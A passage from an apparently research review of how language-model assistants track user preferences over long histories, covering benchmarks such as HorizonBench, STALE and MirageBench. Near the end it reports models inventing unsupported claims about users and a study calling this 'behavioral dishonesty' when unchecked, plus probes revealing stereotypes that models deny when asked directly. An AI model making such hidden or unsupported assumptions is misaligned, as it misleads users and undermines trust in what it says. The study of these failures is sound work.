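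Duan and colleagues then had several models keep a summary of the user's preferences and revise it after each event. They measured how well the models recovered the user's profile at each point in the sequence and fitted a straight line to the results.

Scores were generally higher with the summary than without it, but the summary didn't always become more accurate over time. Gemma3-12B and Qwen3-14B clearly improved with more events, while Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-27B stayed nearly flat or declined slightly. In further results, Qwen3-32B and Llama3.1-8B also departed from the general trend. Duan and colleagues attribute this largely to noise accumulating in long conversations. In their view, models that reason poorly about profiles fail to infer the true preferences and carry their wrong predictions forward.

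This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. The results also fit poorly with the idea that the weaker models are the ones that fail. Gemma3-12B and Qwen3-14B improved, while the larger Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-32B did not. In single conversations, the larger model of each pair had recognized more implicit intentions and given fewer rigid replies.

A flat line can also have causes other than noise. The later conversations may contain little new evidence about the preferences, the model may keep its first description whatever the user says next, or each revision may lose as many correct details as it adds. A decline is more informative because it means the model replaced more right answers with wrong ones than wrong answers with right ones. That would fit Rabin and Schrag's model, in which a reader who misinterprets enough later evidence becomes more confident in an early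 mistake. One could test this explanation by starting the same language model with a correct summary for some users and a wrong one for others, or by having it infer the profile afresh from all ten conversations and comparing the results.

Length alone is an unlikely cause, because the shortest RealPref histories with filler are more than twice as long as these, and RealPref's largest tests are ten times as long. If noise is the cause, it must come from what the user says, such as remarks that reflect a bad day more than a lasting preference.

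### What happens when researchers add noise

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues*, inserted about 3,000 tokens of irrelevant conversation after the part that revealed a preference. Performance on PrefEval questions fell 13% for retrieval methods, 20% for methods that prompt the model to reason step by step, and 6% for their own system, PersonalAgent. PersonalAgent updates a profile after every turn, using only the latest message and the profile so far.

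The profile was therefore the least sensitive to noise of the three approaches, which suggests that noise doesn't always build up in a profile. However, Zhang and colleagues had trained their model, a version of Qwen3-4B, to avoid recording things the user hadn't said. On another dataset, ALOE, they scored how well the model adapted to the user at each turn. When the untrained model updated its profile turn by turn, its score rose from 19.9% at the first turn to 36.8% at the tenth. After reinforcement learning, the score rose from 23.1% to 83.5%. The training and test conversations came from the same dataset, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. Even so, whether more conversation helps seems to depend heavily on how well the model updates its profile, which supports the part of Duan and colleagues' explanation about reasoning.

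The kind of irrelevant material in a model's context also affects how well it answers. In *UTILMEM*, Qing, Shi and Vosoughi (2026) gave models every conversation needed to answer a question, then added irrelevant ones. Some were on unrelated subjects, while others shared keywords with the relevant conversations but had a different purpose. LLM judges compared each answer with a reference written from the relevant conversations alone, on a scale where a lightly reworded copy of the reference scored 100. The three models tested scored between 47 and 57 with 40 similar conversations added, and between about 57 and 60 with 40 unrelated ones.

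Most of the drop in scores came early. One or two similar conversations lowered the score by a quarter, and after about ten, adding more made little difference. Part of the early drop may come from the scoring, since a newly written answer can differ from the reference even without noise. Comparing the two kinds of noise avoids this problem. With ten irrelevant conversations, models scored 8 to 19 points lower when the conversations resembled the relevant ones than when they didn't. Qing and colleagues tested long written answers rather than profile recovery, but the result suggests that a user's other conversations about exercise would interfere more with an inference about exercise than conversations about taxes would.

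Noise can also lower scores simply by displacing useful text. To control for this, *HyperHarness* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared replacing part of a user's history with irrelevant text from product catalogues and deleting the same amount. Its system writes a small program for each user that selects which parts of the history to show the model. On Mem-PAL, in which the model chooses solutions that suit a user, replacing half of the text lowered scores by 9.16 points more than deleting it. On two other tests, the system mostly handled moderate noise well. The experiment covered only 12 users per test and a single run.

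Tan and colleagues also compared a running summary, updated after every 20 events in the user's record, with no history. The table shows the score without history first, then the score with the summary.

| Test | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.8-27B | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaMemv3 (general assistance) | 45.5 → 44.5 | 47.5 → 49.0 | 53.9 → 57.8 |
| Mem-PAL (choosing solutions) | 27.1 → 28.9 | 26.5 → 29.4 | 27.7 → 30.9 |
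| MemoryCD (predicting shopping choices) | 32.6 → 23.3 | 28.2 → 28.8 | 30.0 → 34.7 |

GPT-5.6-Luna, the strongest of the three models, benefited from its summary in every test. Qwen3.5-9B did worse with a summary than with nothing in two of the three tests. The drop was largest in MemoryCD, which asks the model to predict what a user will like in one shop department from their history in others. The summary was at fault rather than the history, because the model scored 34.9 on MemoryCD when it read the most recent records directly and only 23.3 when it used its own summary. Tan and colleagues think that smaller models lose fine details through repeated compression.

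Summarizing can therefore do harm even when the original history is useful. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, which studied problem-solving agents, found three contributing causes: the model loses information when it first condenses the material, its earlier notes bias later ones, and repeated rewriting degrades what it has already recorded. Deleting notes did not cause such damage. LifeSim's summaries are vulnerable to all three problems, and any of them could produce a flat line even if the conversations contained little noise.

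In HorizonBench, models often failed to infer that a preference had changed even when Li and colleagues gave them only the relevant conversations, typically about 5,300 tokens.

### Early assumptions in a conversation without noise

Models can also go wrong when everything the user says is relevant. The clearest evidence is in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, which tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic and summarizing documents, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. It split complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn.

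One of the problems asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The user gives the rate and the target later, and may mention the melting last. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will give three hours and then have to revise its answer.

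Scores averaged 39% lower when models received the instruction in pieces over a conversation than when they received it all at once. Models that received all the pieces in a single list still reached 95.1% of their original scores, so splitting the instruction lost little information. The best runs on each task were only 16% worse than with complete instructions, but the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled. Models could usually still solve the problem if the conversation went well, but often couldn't recover otherwise. Splitting the instruction into two pieces was enough to cause the effect, and the two reasoning models tested did no better than the others.

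Repeating the information helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 90.9% when it received the pieces of information in a single list and 59.1% when they arrived one by one. When the user repeated every piece in a final message, it averaged 76.6%. The model then had the same information as in the single list, so the remaining gap of about 14 points must come from the earlier conversation. The models answered too soon and also relied too much on their earlier attempts.

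Newer models do better but still have the problem. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reproduced drops of at least 31% and found that special training could recover 75% to 100% of the loss. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) retested five models on the same six kinds of task. Splitting the instructions lowered the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for the older GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B.

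The retest also measured how much the models' own earlier replies contributed. The researchers replaced each reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages unchanged and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this corrected 50.9% of the failures but turned 14.7% of the successes into failures. Repeating the word to match the length of the original reply had almost the same effect, so the content of the earlier replies mattered more than their length. Replacing the replies improved average scores on tasks that involved calling software functions but lowered them on programming tasks, where a model may need its earlier work.

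Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that these failures occur because the models, though capable enough, misjudge what the user means. They disagree with the view that the failures show the models are unreliable. The two accounts are similar for preference inference, since in both the model acts on something the user never said.

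The fat-loss conversation in LifeSim follows the same pattern. The assistant assumed that any effective workout would suit the user, and the user's later objection changed little. The rigid-reply rates show that this is common in conversations about preferences, at least with the models of 2025. It is less clear whether this behavior also explains why some running summaries stop improving. Qwen3-14B had the largest loss of the five models in the retest and gave rigid replies more than half the time in LifeSim, yet its summaries became more accurate as events accumulated. This may be because it carried a short summary from one event to the next instead of rereading its own earlier replies.

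## Preferences that change after a life event in HorizonBench

Li and colleagues built HorizonBench to test whether models notice when a user's preferences change after a life event. The simulated users in PrefEval, RealPref and LifeSim-Eval have fixed preferences, so a correct profile stays correct. Real people change, and they seldom tell an assistant which of its assumptions are out of date. For example, someone who used to enjoy long, playful explanations may want short ones after having a baby, but will probably mention only the baby. The 19 November 2026 revision of the HorizonBench paper adds a study of how real people's preferences shift.

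### How the generator changes a preference

A program keeps a record of each simulated user's personality, relationships, past events and preferences. The record links preferences that depend on one another, such as diet, choice of restaurant and plans with friends. The models under test see only the conversations, not the record. Claude Sonnet 4.5, o3 and Gemini 3 Flash each generated 120 simulated users.

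At each step of a six-month timeline, HorizonBench's generator picks an event that fits the user's life so far. Some events change two to five linked preferences, and the record stores each new value with the reason for it. The generator then writes a short conversation in which the user mentions the event but doesn't say what they now prefer. The user may reveal the new preference in a later conversation, but often never does.

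A preference can be tested once the user has gone 30 days without expressing it. A life event doesn't restart this count, because the user hasn't restated the preference. The generator writes a new conversation in which the preference matters, along with five candidate assistant replies. One reply fits the user's current preference, and the other four fit different values of the same preference. If the preference has changed, one of those four fits the old value.

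HorizonBench then keeps only the questions that five models all get wrong without the full history. Of 45,006 candidates, 4,245 remain, and 2,484 of these concern a preference that has changed. The histories average about 163,000 tokens.

### A restaurant owner who stops wanting stories

One simulated user, Mei Ling Chen, runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September, after a breakup, she tells the assistant that she needs someone to listen, not lecture. She likes the imagery in its replies and asks for more stories. Her preference in the hidden record is for replies in the form of a story.

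The user's restaurant has a fire in October. In November she wins a national heritage award and then announces that she is running for city council. According to the record, the campaign changes her preference from stories to step-by-step plans. In December, on the eve of a live radio debate about rezoning her block, she tells the assistant she is still shaky and asks for "a confidence jolt".

The five replies are a story about a lone advocate walking to City Hall, a three-step plan for the debate, questions to reflect on, quick tips, and simple sympathy. All five would suit a nervous speaker. The plan is the correct answer, and the story fits the user's old preference.

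A candidate for city council could still enjoy stories, so the answer may not follow from the event. Li and colleagues tested this with human annotators on 60 questions. Three people saw the user's profile, the preference in question, its old value and the user's messages about the event, then chose which of the five values now described the user. The majority's choice matched the generator's answer on 86.7% of the questions, and on 83.3% of the 36 for which the event was the only evidence. The annotators had an easier task than the models, because they knew which preference to consider and could guess that it had changed.

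The replies must also express the intended preferences clearly. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each read 5,000 replies one at a time and identified the intended value in about 82%. If the two kinds of error are independent, roughly 70% of the questions about changed preferences have both a predictable change and a correct reply that clearly reflects it. Even a perfect reader of the history might therefore score well below 100%.

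### How stable people's preferences are

Li and colleagues set the rate at which preferences change in the generator using a study of 160 people, who completed seven surveys over 13 weeks. In each survey, participants rated 52 preferences on a seven-point scale, on topics such as spicy food, crowds, exercise and competition. They also described a new event they expected within two weeks, chose six preferences relevant to it, and rated those before and after the event. The researchers collected 83,024 ratings.

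The estimate uses 470 events that had happened or were under way by the next survey. Li and colleagues counted an event as changing preferences if two to five of its six ratings moved by at least three points, and 17.5% of events met this standard. The share depends heavily on the threshold, and is 69.6% for changes of at least one point, 45.7% for at least two and 6.6% for at least four.

Small shifts are therefore common and large ones fairly rare, even among preferences that people had marked as relevant to the event. Some of the large shifts would probably have happened without the event, since a person can rate the same thing differently on a bad day. A comparison with events that participants cancelled would help show which shifts the event caused, but the estimate excludes them. A change over two weeks may also be temporary. Almost all the participants were under 40, and 86.9% worked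 in data annotation or AI training, so the rate may differ for other people.

*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* suggests much less stability, estimating that about 27% of the variation is stable. The study took three posts from each of 1,667 Reddit users, each from a different forum, and had GPT-4o answer personality questionnaires as if it were the posts' author. When the researchers sorted the posts into six psychological types, 94.7% of users had posts in at least two types.

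Much of this variation may come from the measurement. The researchers prepared the posts for GPT-4o in two ways, and the two sets of scores for the same trait had an average correlation of only 0.06. They point out that the overall shape of each profile agreed much better, at 0.71, but this can happen because some traits receive higher scores than others for nearly everyone. No human checked the profiles. A post in a depression forum and a post about savings would also show different sides of a person even if their tastes had not changed. For an assistant that needs to know what someone likes, the survey ratings are better evidence.

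A preference that seems to have changed may instead depend on the situation. In Gao and colleagues' S2Pref dataset, a simulated user likes adventurous outings with friends and safe ones with family. An assistant that helps him plan a cliff climb and later a quiet picnic might infer that he no longer likes adventure. If he then requests weekend ideas without saying who is coming, the assistant should ask him.

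Models rarely ask a suitable question when a user's preference differs between two situations and the request doesn't specify which one applies. Gao and colleagues tested five large models on such requests. When the models saw only the relevant conversations, GLM-4.6 asked a suitable question 12.05% of the time, and the other four did so less than 4% of the time. Most often, a model recommended something that suited one situation without mentioning the other. When the history also covered the user's other situational preferences, GLM-4.6 asked only 6.86% of the time.

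The five large models needed about six or seven turns of dialogue on average to identify a situational preference, and two smaller ones needed eight or more, even though these conversations were rich in evidence. S2Pref can't show how common situational preferences are in real life, because it gives every user five stable and five situational ones.

### The old preference has a small pull

Li and colleagues tested 25 models on HorizonBench with the full history. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing.

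| Model | Changed preferences | Unchanged preferences | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.3% | 54.8% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.4% | 45.3% | 41.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.6% | 36.0% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4o | 23.9% | 25.7% | 24.6% |
| GPT-5 | 12.2% | 15.4% | 13.5% |

The scores below 20% are largely due to the filter. The benchmark keeps only questions that all five filter models get wrong without the history, so the reply that seems most natural out of context is usually wrong. A model that makes little use of the history will tend to pick that reply and score below chance. If all five filter models had guessed at random, about 33% of the candidate questions (0.8⁵) would have passed. Only 9.4% did, so the models must often have found the right reply without the history.

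A looser filter, which required only three of the five models to fail, raised average accuracy on the questions written by o3 from 27.0% to 38.9%, and Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 53.2% to 73.7%. The absolute scores are therefore a poor guide to how often an assistant would misjudge a real user, and comparisons within the benchmark are more informative.

All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but by only 2.7 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 4.2). Even on unchanged preferences, they averaged 27.9% accuracy. Most of the difficulty therefore comes from finding a preference in a very long history and recognizing which of five closely matched replies reflects it, rather than from the change itself.

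The errors are more direct evidence that models fail to update their beliefs. If models chose among the four wrong replies at random, 25% of their errors on changed preferences would match the old preference. The actual share was 29.2%. About three quarters of the answers were wrong, so the excess is roughly three answers in every hundred.

Even this excess comes mainly from one set of questions. Models chose the old preference in 38.2% of their errors on o3's questions, compared with 25.7% on Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash's. The way o3 writes its stories or replies may make models more likely to choose the old preference. The accuracy gap between changed and unchanged preferences was more consistent, at 2.5 to 2.9 points in all three sets.

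Frequency of mention doesn't seem to explain why models choose the old preference. In about two thirds of cases, the history mentioned the new preference more often than the old one. On two of the three sets of questions, models scored higher when the old preference was mentioned more often.

Even with at most 14 days of history, models scored 5.7 points lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, and 47.7% of their errors matched the old preference. Li and colleagues also rewrote the conversations behind o3's questions to make users express their preferences more openly or more subtly. Average accuracy was 27.9% with the open version and 26.4% with the subtle one, a much smaller difference than one would expect from RealPref. The gap between changed and unchanged preferences was 1.8 points in the open version and 3.6 in the subtle one.

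### One sentence that states the change

A further experiment tested whether models fail because they can't find the evidence or because they don't draw the right conclusion from it. Li and colleagues gave two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, 200 questions about changed preferences, each with three versions of the history. The first was the full history. The second kept only the conversations that expressed the old preference, the one that mentioned the life event, and any later ones that expressed the new preference. The third was the second plus a sentence in which the user said outright that the preference had changed and what it was now.

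The table shows how often each model answered correctly and how often it chose the old preference, both as shares of all answers.

| What the model read | Typical length in tokens | GPT-6 Astra: correct | GPT-6 Astra: old preference | Gemini 4 Argon: correct | Gemini 4 Argon: old preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 117,000 | 28.5% | 29.5% | 63.5% | 19.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 5,300 | 27.0% | 38.0% | 58.0% | 23.5% |
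| Relevant conversations, with the change stated | 5,300 | 49.0% | 24.5% | 69.0% | 17.0% |

Removing more than 95% of the text helped neither model. Reading only the relevant passage did help in Hayashi and Shin's experiment, but that passage revealed the preference itself. In HorizonBench, the model often had to work out from an event that an earlier preference no longer applied. Both models did slightly better with the full history, perhaps because it contained other signs of how the user's life had changed.

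Stating the change raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 22 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 11. The gains were largest on the 109 questions where the event had been the only evidence, with GPT-6 Astra rising from 20.2% to 46.8% and Gemini 4 Argon from 51.4% to 63.3%.

Li and colleagues used 195 of the questions to test whether any extra sentence would have had the same effect. A remark about clearing out an email inbox left GPT-6 Astra's score almost unchanged, while a paraphrase that conveyed the new preference without naming it added 16.9 points. This model clearly improved because of the information in the sentence. Gemini 4 Argon gained 6.7 points from the paraphrase but also 4.6 from the irrelevant remark, so the evidence that it struggles to infer changed preferences is much weaker.

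The experiment also covers only preferences that changed. Restating an unchanged preference might help too, since the model would not have to infer it from older hints. Part of the 22-point gain could therefore come from stating a preference plainly, whether or not it had changed.

GPT-6 Astra still missed half the questions when the user had just stated the new preference. Unclear replies can explain only some of these errors, because it had recognized the intended value in 81.6% of the replies it read one at a time. It also seems to have had trouble acting on what it knew, as did the models tested by Feng and colleagues. Ambiguous events can't explain its poor results, because it scored only 33.3% with the full history on 42 questions where all three human annotators had agreed with the generator. Gemini 4 Argon scored 76.2% on the same questions.

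Models can handle a stated change well when the question also asks for the latest value. In *When Context Changes* (2026), a simulated user says they have switched from a visual learning style to reading, and later mentions the old style as no longer current. One test varied where this mention appeared. GPT-4o never gave the old style as the current one. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, did so 14.8% of the time, rising to 36.7% when the mention came closer to the question.

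### Why search and notes do not solve the problem

Li and colleagues' short histories are what a perfect search would return. Neither model did better with them than with the full history, so improving retrieval alone would probably not help much on these questions.

Real searches are far from perfect. A conversation about running for office may share few words with a request for confidence. Mei Ling's talk about her breakup has more in common with that request, so a keyword search is likely to favour evidence of the old preference. This may be why keyword search did worse than random selection at finding the event. *PACMI* (2026) similarly notes that an outdated memory can remain highly relevant to a question, so relevance alone is a poor guide to whether a memory is still true.

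Both models scored lower when they answered from notes. Li and colleagues had them read the relevant past conversations and write up to 400 words of notes, and told them to record any preference that had changed and why. The models then answered from the notes and the current conversation. GPT-6 Astra scored 21.5%, down from 27.0% when it read the conversations directly, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 42.0%, down from 58.0%. Gemini 4 Argon also chose the old preference in 31.5% of its answers, up from 23.5%. A model that fails to infer that an event has changed a preference will record the old preference as current.

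### Broken legs and cycling in STALE

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied the same difficulty with changes that follow more firmly from the evidence. In one example, a user says they enjoy cycling to work every day, and months later says they have broken a leg playing basketball. They never mention cycling again, but an assistant that recommends a bike route the next day has failed to infer that they can't cycle with a broken leg. Almost anyone would make this inference, whereas people could reasonably disagree about whether a council candidate still wants stories.

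The test has 400 such cases in histories of up to 150,000 tokens. Human experts reviewed the cases. In half of them, the new remark concerns the same fact as the old one, as when a user who lived in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a flat in Portland. In the other half, a change in one part of life affects another, as with the broken leg.

Chao and colleagues asked three questions about each case. In the direct question, they asked whether the old information was still true, such as whether the user still cycles to work. In the misleading question, they assumed it was, for example by asking for a bike maintenance plan because the user rides every day. The third was an ordinary request, such as planning this week's commute, that mentioned neither the old information nor the new.

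The first figure in each table cell is for changes to the same fact, and the second is for changes with consequences elsewhere. Mem0, LightMem and CUPMem are memory systems that all used GPT-4o-mini to write their answers.

| System | Direct question | Misleading question | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% / 69.0% | 30.0% / 14.0% | 71.0% / 55.0% | 55.2% |
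| GPT-5.4 | 35.0% / 9.0% | 2.0% / 2.0% | 29.0% / 17.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0% / 9.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 11.0% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| Mem0 | 17.0% / 3.5% | 1.0% / 0.0% | 22.0% / 6.5% | 8.3% |
| LightMem | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1.0% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMem | 91.0% / 89.0% | 78.0% / 75.0% | 32.0% / 43.0% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro could usually recognize that information was out of date when someone asked, but it did much worse when the question took the old information for granted. This would matter for Ana, whose questions about gym routines would take for granted what the assistant ought to check.

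Mem0 left GPT-4o-mini's overall score almost unchanged. It helped with ordinary requests, which is in line with Feng and colleagues' finding that short stored facts are easier to act on, but it made the model worse at recognizing outdated information. Storing conversations as separate facts does not by itself show which facts are still true. For example, memory can contain both "cycles to work" and "broke a leg" without the two contradicting each other.

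Chao and colleagues examined this problem in LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems they tested. When LightMem stored a new remark, the outdated information was among the three most similar entries in 60.5% of cases, but the system marked only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update, so both versions stayed in memory. For direct questions, LightMem retrieved the new evidence 77.5% of the time but ranked the old evidence first 88.2% of the time.

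Ranking explained only some of LightMem's failures. For ordinary requests, the old evidence came first 25.5% of the time, but LightMem still failed in 78.6% of the cases where it had retrieved the new evidence.

Chao and colleagues designed CUPMem to resolve the conflict when the new remark arrives. A model searches for stored facts that the remark might affect, including facts in other areas of life. It then keeps each fact, replaces it, marks it as outdated, or marks the current situation as unknown. The system answers later questions from the facts that are still active and treats the outdated ones as history.

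Keeping the history is sensible because a user with a broken leg may still like cycling, even though a bike route would be bad advice for a few months. If the preference is marked as unsuitable for now rather than deleted, the system can use it again once the leg heals, without having to relearn it. *PACMI* also recommends keeping outdated memories as historical records and re-examining related entries, such as assumptions about a user's commute.

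CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, with most of the gain on direct and misleading questions. On ordinary requests, which are closest to normal use, it scored 32.0% and 43.0%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro given the full history. A correct memory evidently doesn't ensure that a weak model will use it. CUPMem can also track only a fixed list of areas of life, and it cost about 37 cents per history, compared with 2 cents for LightMem.

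STALE's histories are still simpler than a real user's. Each contains one change, and the surrounding conversations come from a separate dataset. Most cases concern circumstances such as health, work or housing, and preferences are only one of ten categories. A taste that fades gradually, with no event to mark the change, would give a model even less evidence.

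## Profiles filled with guesses in MirageBench

Besides keeping profile entries that are no longer true, models make claims about users that never had any support. In *The Personalization Mirage* (August 2026), Sun, Zhang and Sheng used a test called MirageBench to measure how often this happens. They gave a model three facts about a simulated user, asked for something personal, such as a dating profile, and counted the claims in the answer that went beyond those facts.

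### Four kinds of claim

Each of the 150 simulated users has a profile of 15 attributes, such as occupation, pets and living situation, and makes three remarks that reveal only a few of them. One user works as a software engineer at a startup in Seattle, went rock climbing last weekend, and has a cat that knocked over a cup of coffee. A third of the users fit common stereotypes, a third defy them, and a third are neutral.

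The model reads the three remarks and an instruction to be specific and personal. It then does six tasks: writing a dating profile, planning a weekend in an unfamiliar city, writing a letter of recommendation, choosing a birthday gift for $100, describing the user's home, and naming what stresses the user most.

An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.7, picks out every claim about the user and sorts each one into one of four classes. The table gives an example of each class.

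| What the user revealed | Claim | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went climbing and found it amazing | The user enjoys rock climbing | Grounded | Restates the remark |
| Was still watching anime at 4 a.m. | The user might be a night owl | Reasonable | Takes one step of common sense |
| Is a software engineer | The user's apartment has a modern, functional design | Stereotype | Relies on an idea about software engineers |
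| Climbs and has a cat | The user wants to meet someone with the same passion for adventure | Fabricated | Has no support in the remarks |

The over-inference rate is the number of stereotype and fabricated claims divided by the total number of claims. An answer made up of these four claims would score 2/4, or 50%. The judge also sees the user's full profile, but uses it only to record whether each claim is true, so a correct guess can still count as over-inference.

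The night owl example shows that the judge can be generous, since one late night is weak evidence of a habit. A human annotator who labelled 400 claims without seeing the judge's labels was slightly stricter. The two agreed on the class of 89.8% of the claims, and on whether a claim was over-inference for 95.0%. The annotator rejected 14 of the 100 sampled claims that the judge had called reasonable. If the same pattern held across the whole test, the average over-inference rate would be about 45% instead of the judge's 41.6%. This correction is rough because it rests on one person's labels.

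### Rates by model and by task

Sun and colleagues tested 12 models, which made 143,616 claims in total. The last column of the table shows the rate each model reported when it checked its own answers.

| Model | Stereotype | Fabricated | Over-inference, by the judge | Over-inference, by the model's own audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.3% | 23.8% | 35.1% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.7% | 24.7% | 35.4% | 41.6% |
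| GPT-5.4 nano | 8.6% | 29.0% | 37.6% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.4% | 29.0% | 38.5% | 46.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 12.2% | 28.0% | 40.2% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.8% | 28.3% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12.5% | 30.6% | 43.1% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 11.8% | 32.7% | 44.5% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10.3% | 34.3% | 44.6% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.1% | 38.0% | 45.1% | 20.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10.7% | 34.7% | 45.4% | 40.8% |
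| Qwen3-8B | 9.3% | 39.4% | 48.7% | 13.0% |

Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of claims were over-inferred, and invention was about three times as common as stereotyping. Models that made more claims did not consistently have higher rates of over-inference. Gemini 3.1 Pro made more claims than most and had the lowest rate, while GPT-4o-mini made relatively few and had one of the highest.

Claude Opus 4.6 may have scored well partly because the judge came from its own family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Claude and GPT judges tend to score models from their own families higher. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found the same tendency in four families of open models, where an answer gained 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points of support when the judge came from the same family as the model that wrote it. Their judges chose the better of two answers, a task that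 probably depends more on taste than classifying claims does. Still, correcting for a bias of that size could move Claude Opus 4.6 from second place to the middle of the table. The bias couldn't explain why all the rates are so high.

The task mattered more than the model.

| Task | Over-inference | Fabricated | Stereotype | Reasonable | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing the user's home | 57.8% | 38.0% | 19.8% | 27.2% | 15.0% |
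| Letter of recommendation | 48.2% | 40.4% | 7.8% | 39.8% | 12.0% |
| Main source of stress | 39.8% | 30.7% | 9.1% | 38.2% | 22.0% |
| Weekend itinerary | 38.7% | 28.5% | 10.2% | 35.3% | 26.0% |
| Dating profile | 28.5% | 24.0% | 4.5% | 37.5% | 34.0% |
| Birthday gift | 27.0% | 18.3% | 8.8% | 32.9% | 40.0% |

A model can choose a gift from a stated hobby, such as a chalk bag for someone who climbs. It usually has no information about the user's home, so it uses the user's job instead. Letters of recommendation contain few stereotypes but many invented achievements, such as mentoring junior colleagues.

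Models over-inferred in 44.8% of their claims about users who fit a stereotype, 43.9% about neutral users and 37.0% about users who defied one. The models saw only the three remarks, so the difference must come from what those remarks suggested. One user who defies stereotypes teaches kindergarten, knits, and has just lifted 500 pounds, so a model has no ready-made type to base its guesses on. *PersonaMem-v2* found that models were less accurate about preferences that go against a stereotype. The two results are compatible because a model may make fewer unsupported guesses about an unusual person and still get more of them wrong.

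### Requests that call for invention

Some of these tasks require the model to invent something. A user who asks what the model thinks their home looks like wants a guess, and a letter of recommendation without achievements would be useless. The scoring doesn't account for this. In the itinerary task, the claim that the user is planning a weekend trip counts as fabricated, even though the user has just asked for an itinerary.

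Sun and colleagues accept that this makes the rates for such tasks an upper limit. They defend the rule by arguing that a real assistant cannot know directly what the user intends. That defence is weak for the trip, because the request itself is evidence of what the user intends. The objection is weaker for the gift, where the model could have relied on a stated hobby but 27.0% of claims were still unsupported.

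Counting true guesses as errors may also seem odd, because many software engineers do live in modern apartments and a good recommendation often depends on a guess. Since it includes true guesses, the headline rate doesn't measure how often an assistant would be wrong about someone. Sun and colleagues conclude that eliminating over-inference would mean eliminating personalization. They suggest labelling each stored claim by its source so that later answers don't treat a guess as a fact.

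Three remarks are also very little evidence, and profiles can be much better supported when there is more. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) checked 1,288 claims from 50 profiles against the users' posts. At least one post supported 88.2% of the claims, and a smaller human check found 87.5%. Writing a profile from posts is also a more factual task than describing a stranger's home, so the amount of evidence is probably not the only reason for the lower error rate.

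More evidence alone doesn't keep guesses out of a profile. *RealCompanion* (2026), a dataset built from real long-term conversations, rejected 2,654 of 7,176 candidate profile claims, or 37.0%. Of these, 1,508 cited no evidence, 693 went beyond the evidence they cited, and 453 were unreliable. Some of the uncited claims may have been true. Even after this filtering, an audit found no support for 455 of the 3,378 surviving claims it judged, or about 13%.

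### More cautious when asked directly

Sun and colleagues also asked the models to list every claim they could reasonably infer from the three remarks. The judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of these claims incorrect. Sun and colleagues call the contrast a form of "behavioral dishonesty", in which models recognize that some inferences are unwarranted but make them anyway when nobody is checking.

The evidence for this is weak. A rate of incorrect claims may not measure the same thing as over-inference, since an unsupported claim can be correct. The prompts also differed, with one asking for reasonable inferences and the other for specific, personal answers. The contrast shows only that models can be careful when a prompt asks for care.

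An earlier experiment gives better evidence that direct questions can fail to reveal what a model assumes. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) wrote conversations in which simulated users mentioned food, drinks, hobbies or character traits that people associate with a particular group. When users who had never stated their background asked a direct question such as "What is my race?", the three small open models tested named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers.

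The researchers then used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity which group it associates with the user. The probe for Gemma 2 9B predicted "Asian" 98.8% of the time after conversations with stereotypically Asian content, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and zero. The assumption could also affect what a model wrote. When a user who had never mentioned their background asked for a story about a festival from their culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

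Telling the model the truth helped but didn't always prevent errors. When users stated their gender and then discussed hobbies associated with another gender, the probe for Llama predicted the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. Adjusting the model's internal activity towards the stated group largely corrected such errors, but it didn't reliably stop the models from guessing when the user hadn't stated a group.

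### Models as auditors of their own answers

After each MirageBench answer, the model listed the claims it had made and sorted them into the same four classes. A developer might use this kind of self-check to try to catch unsupported claims.

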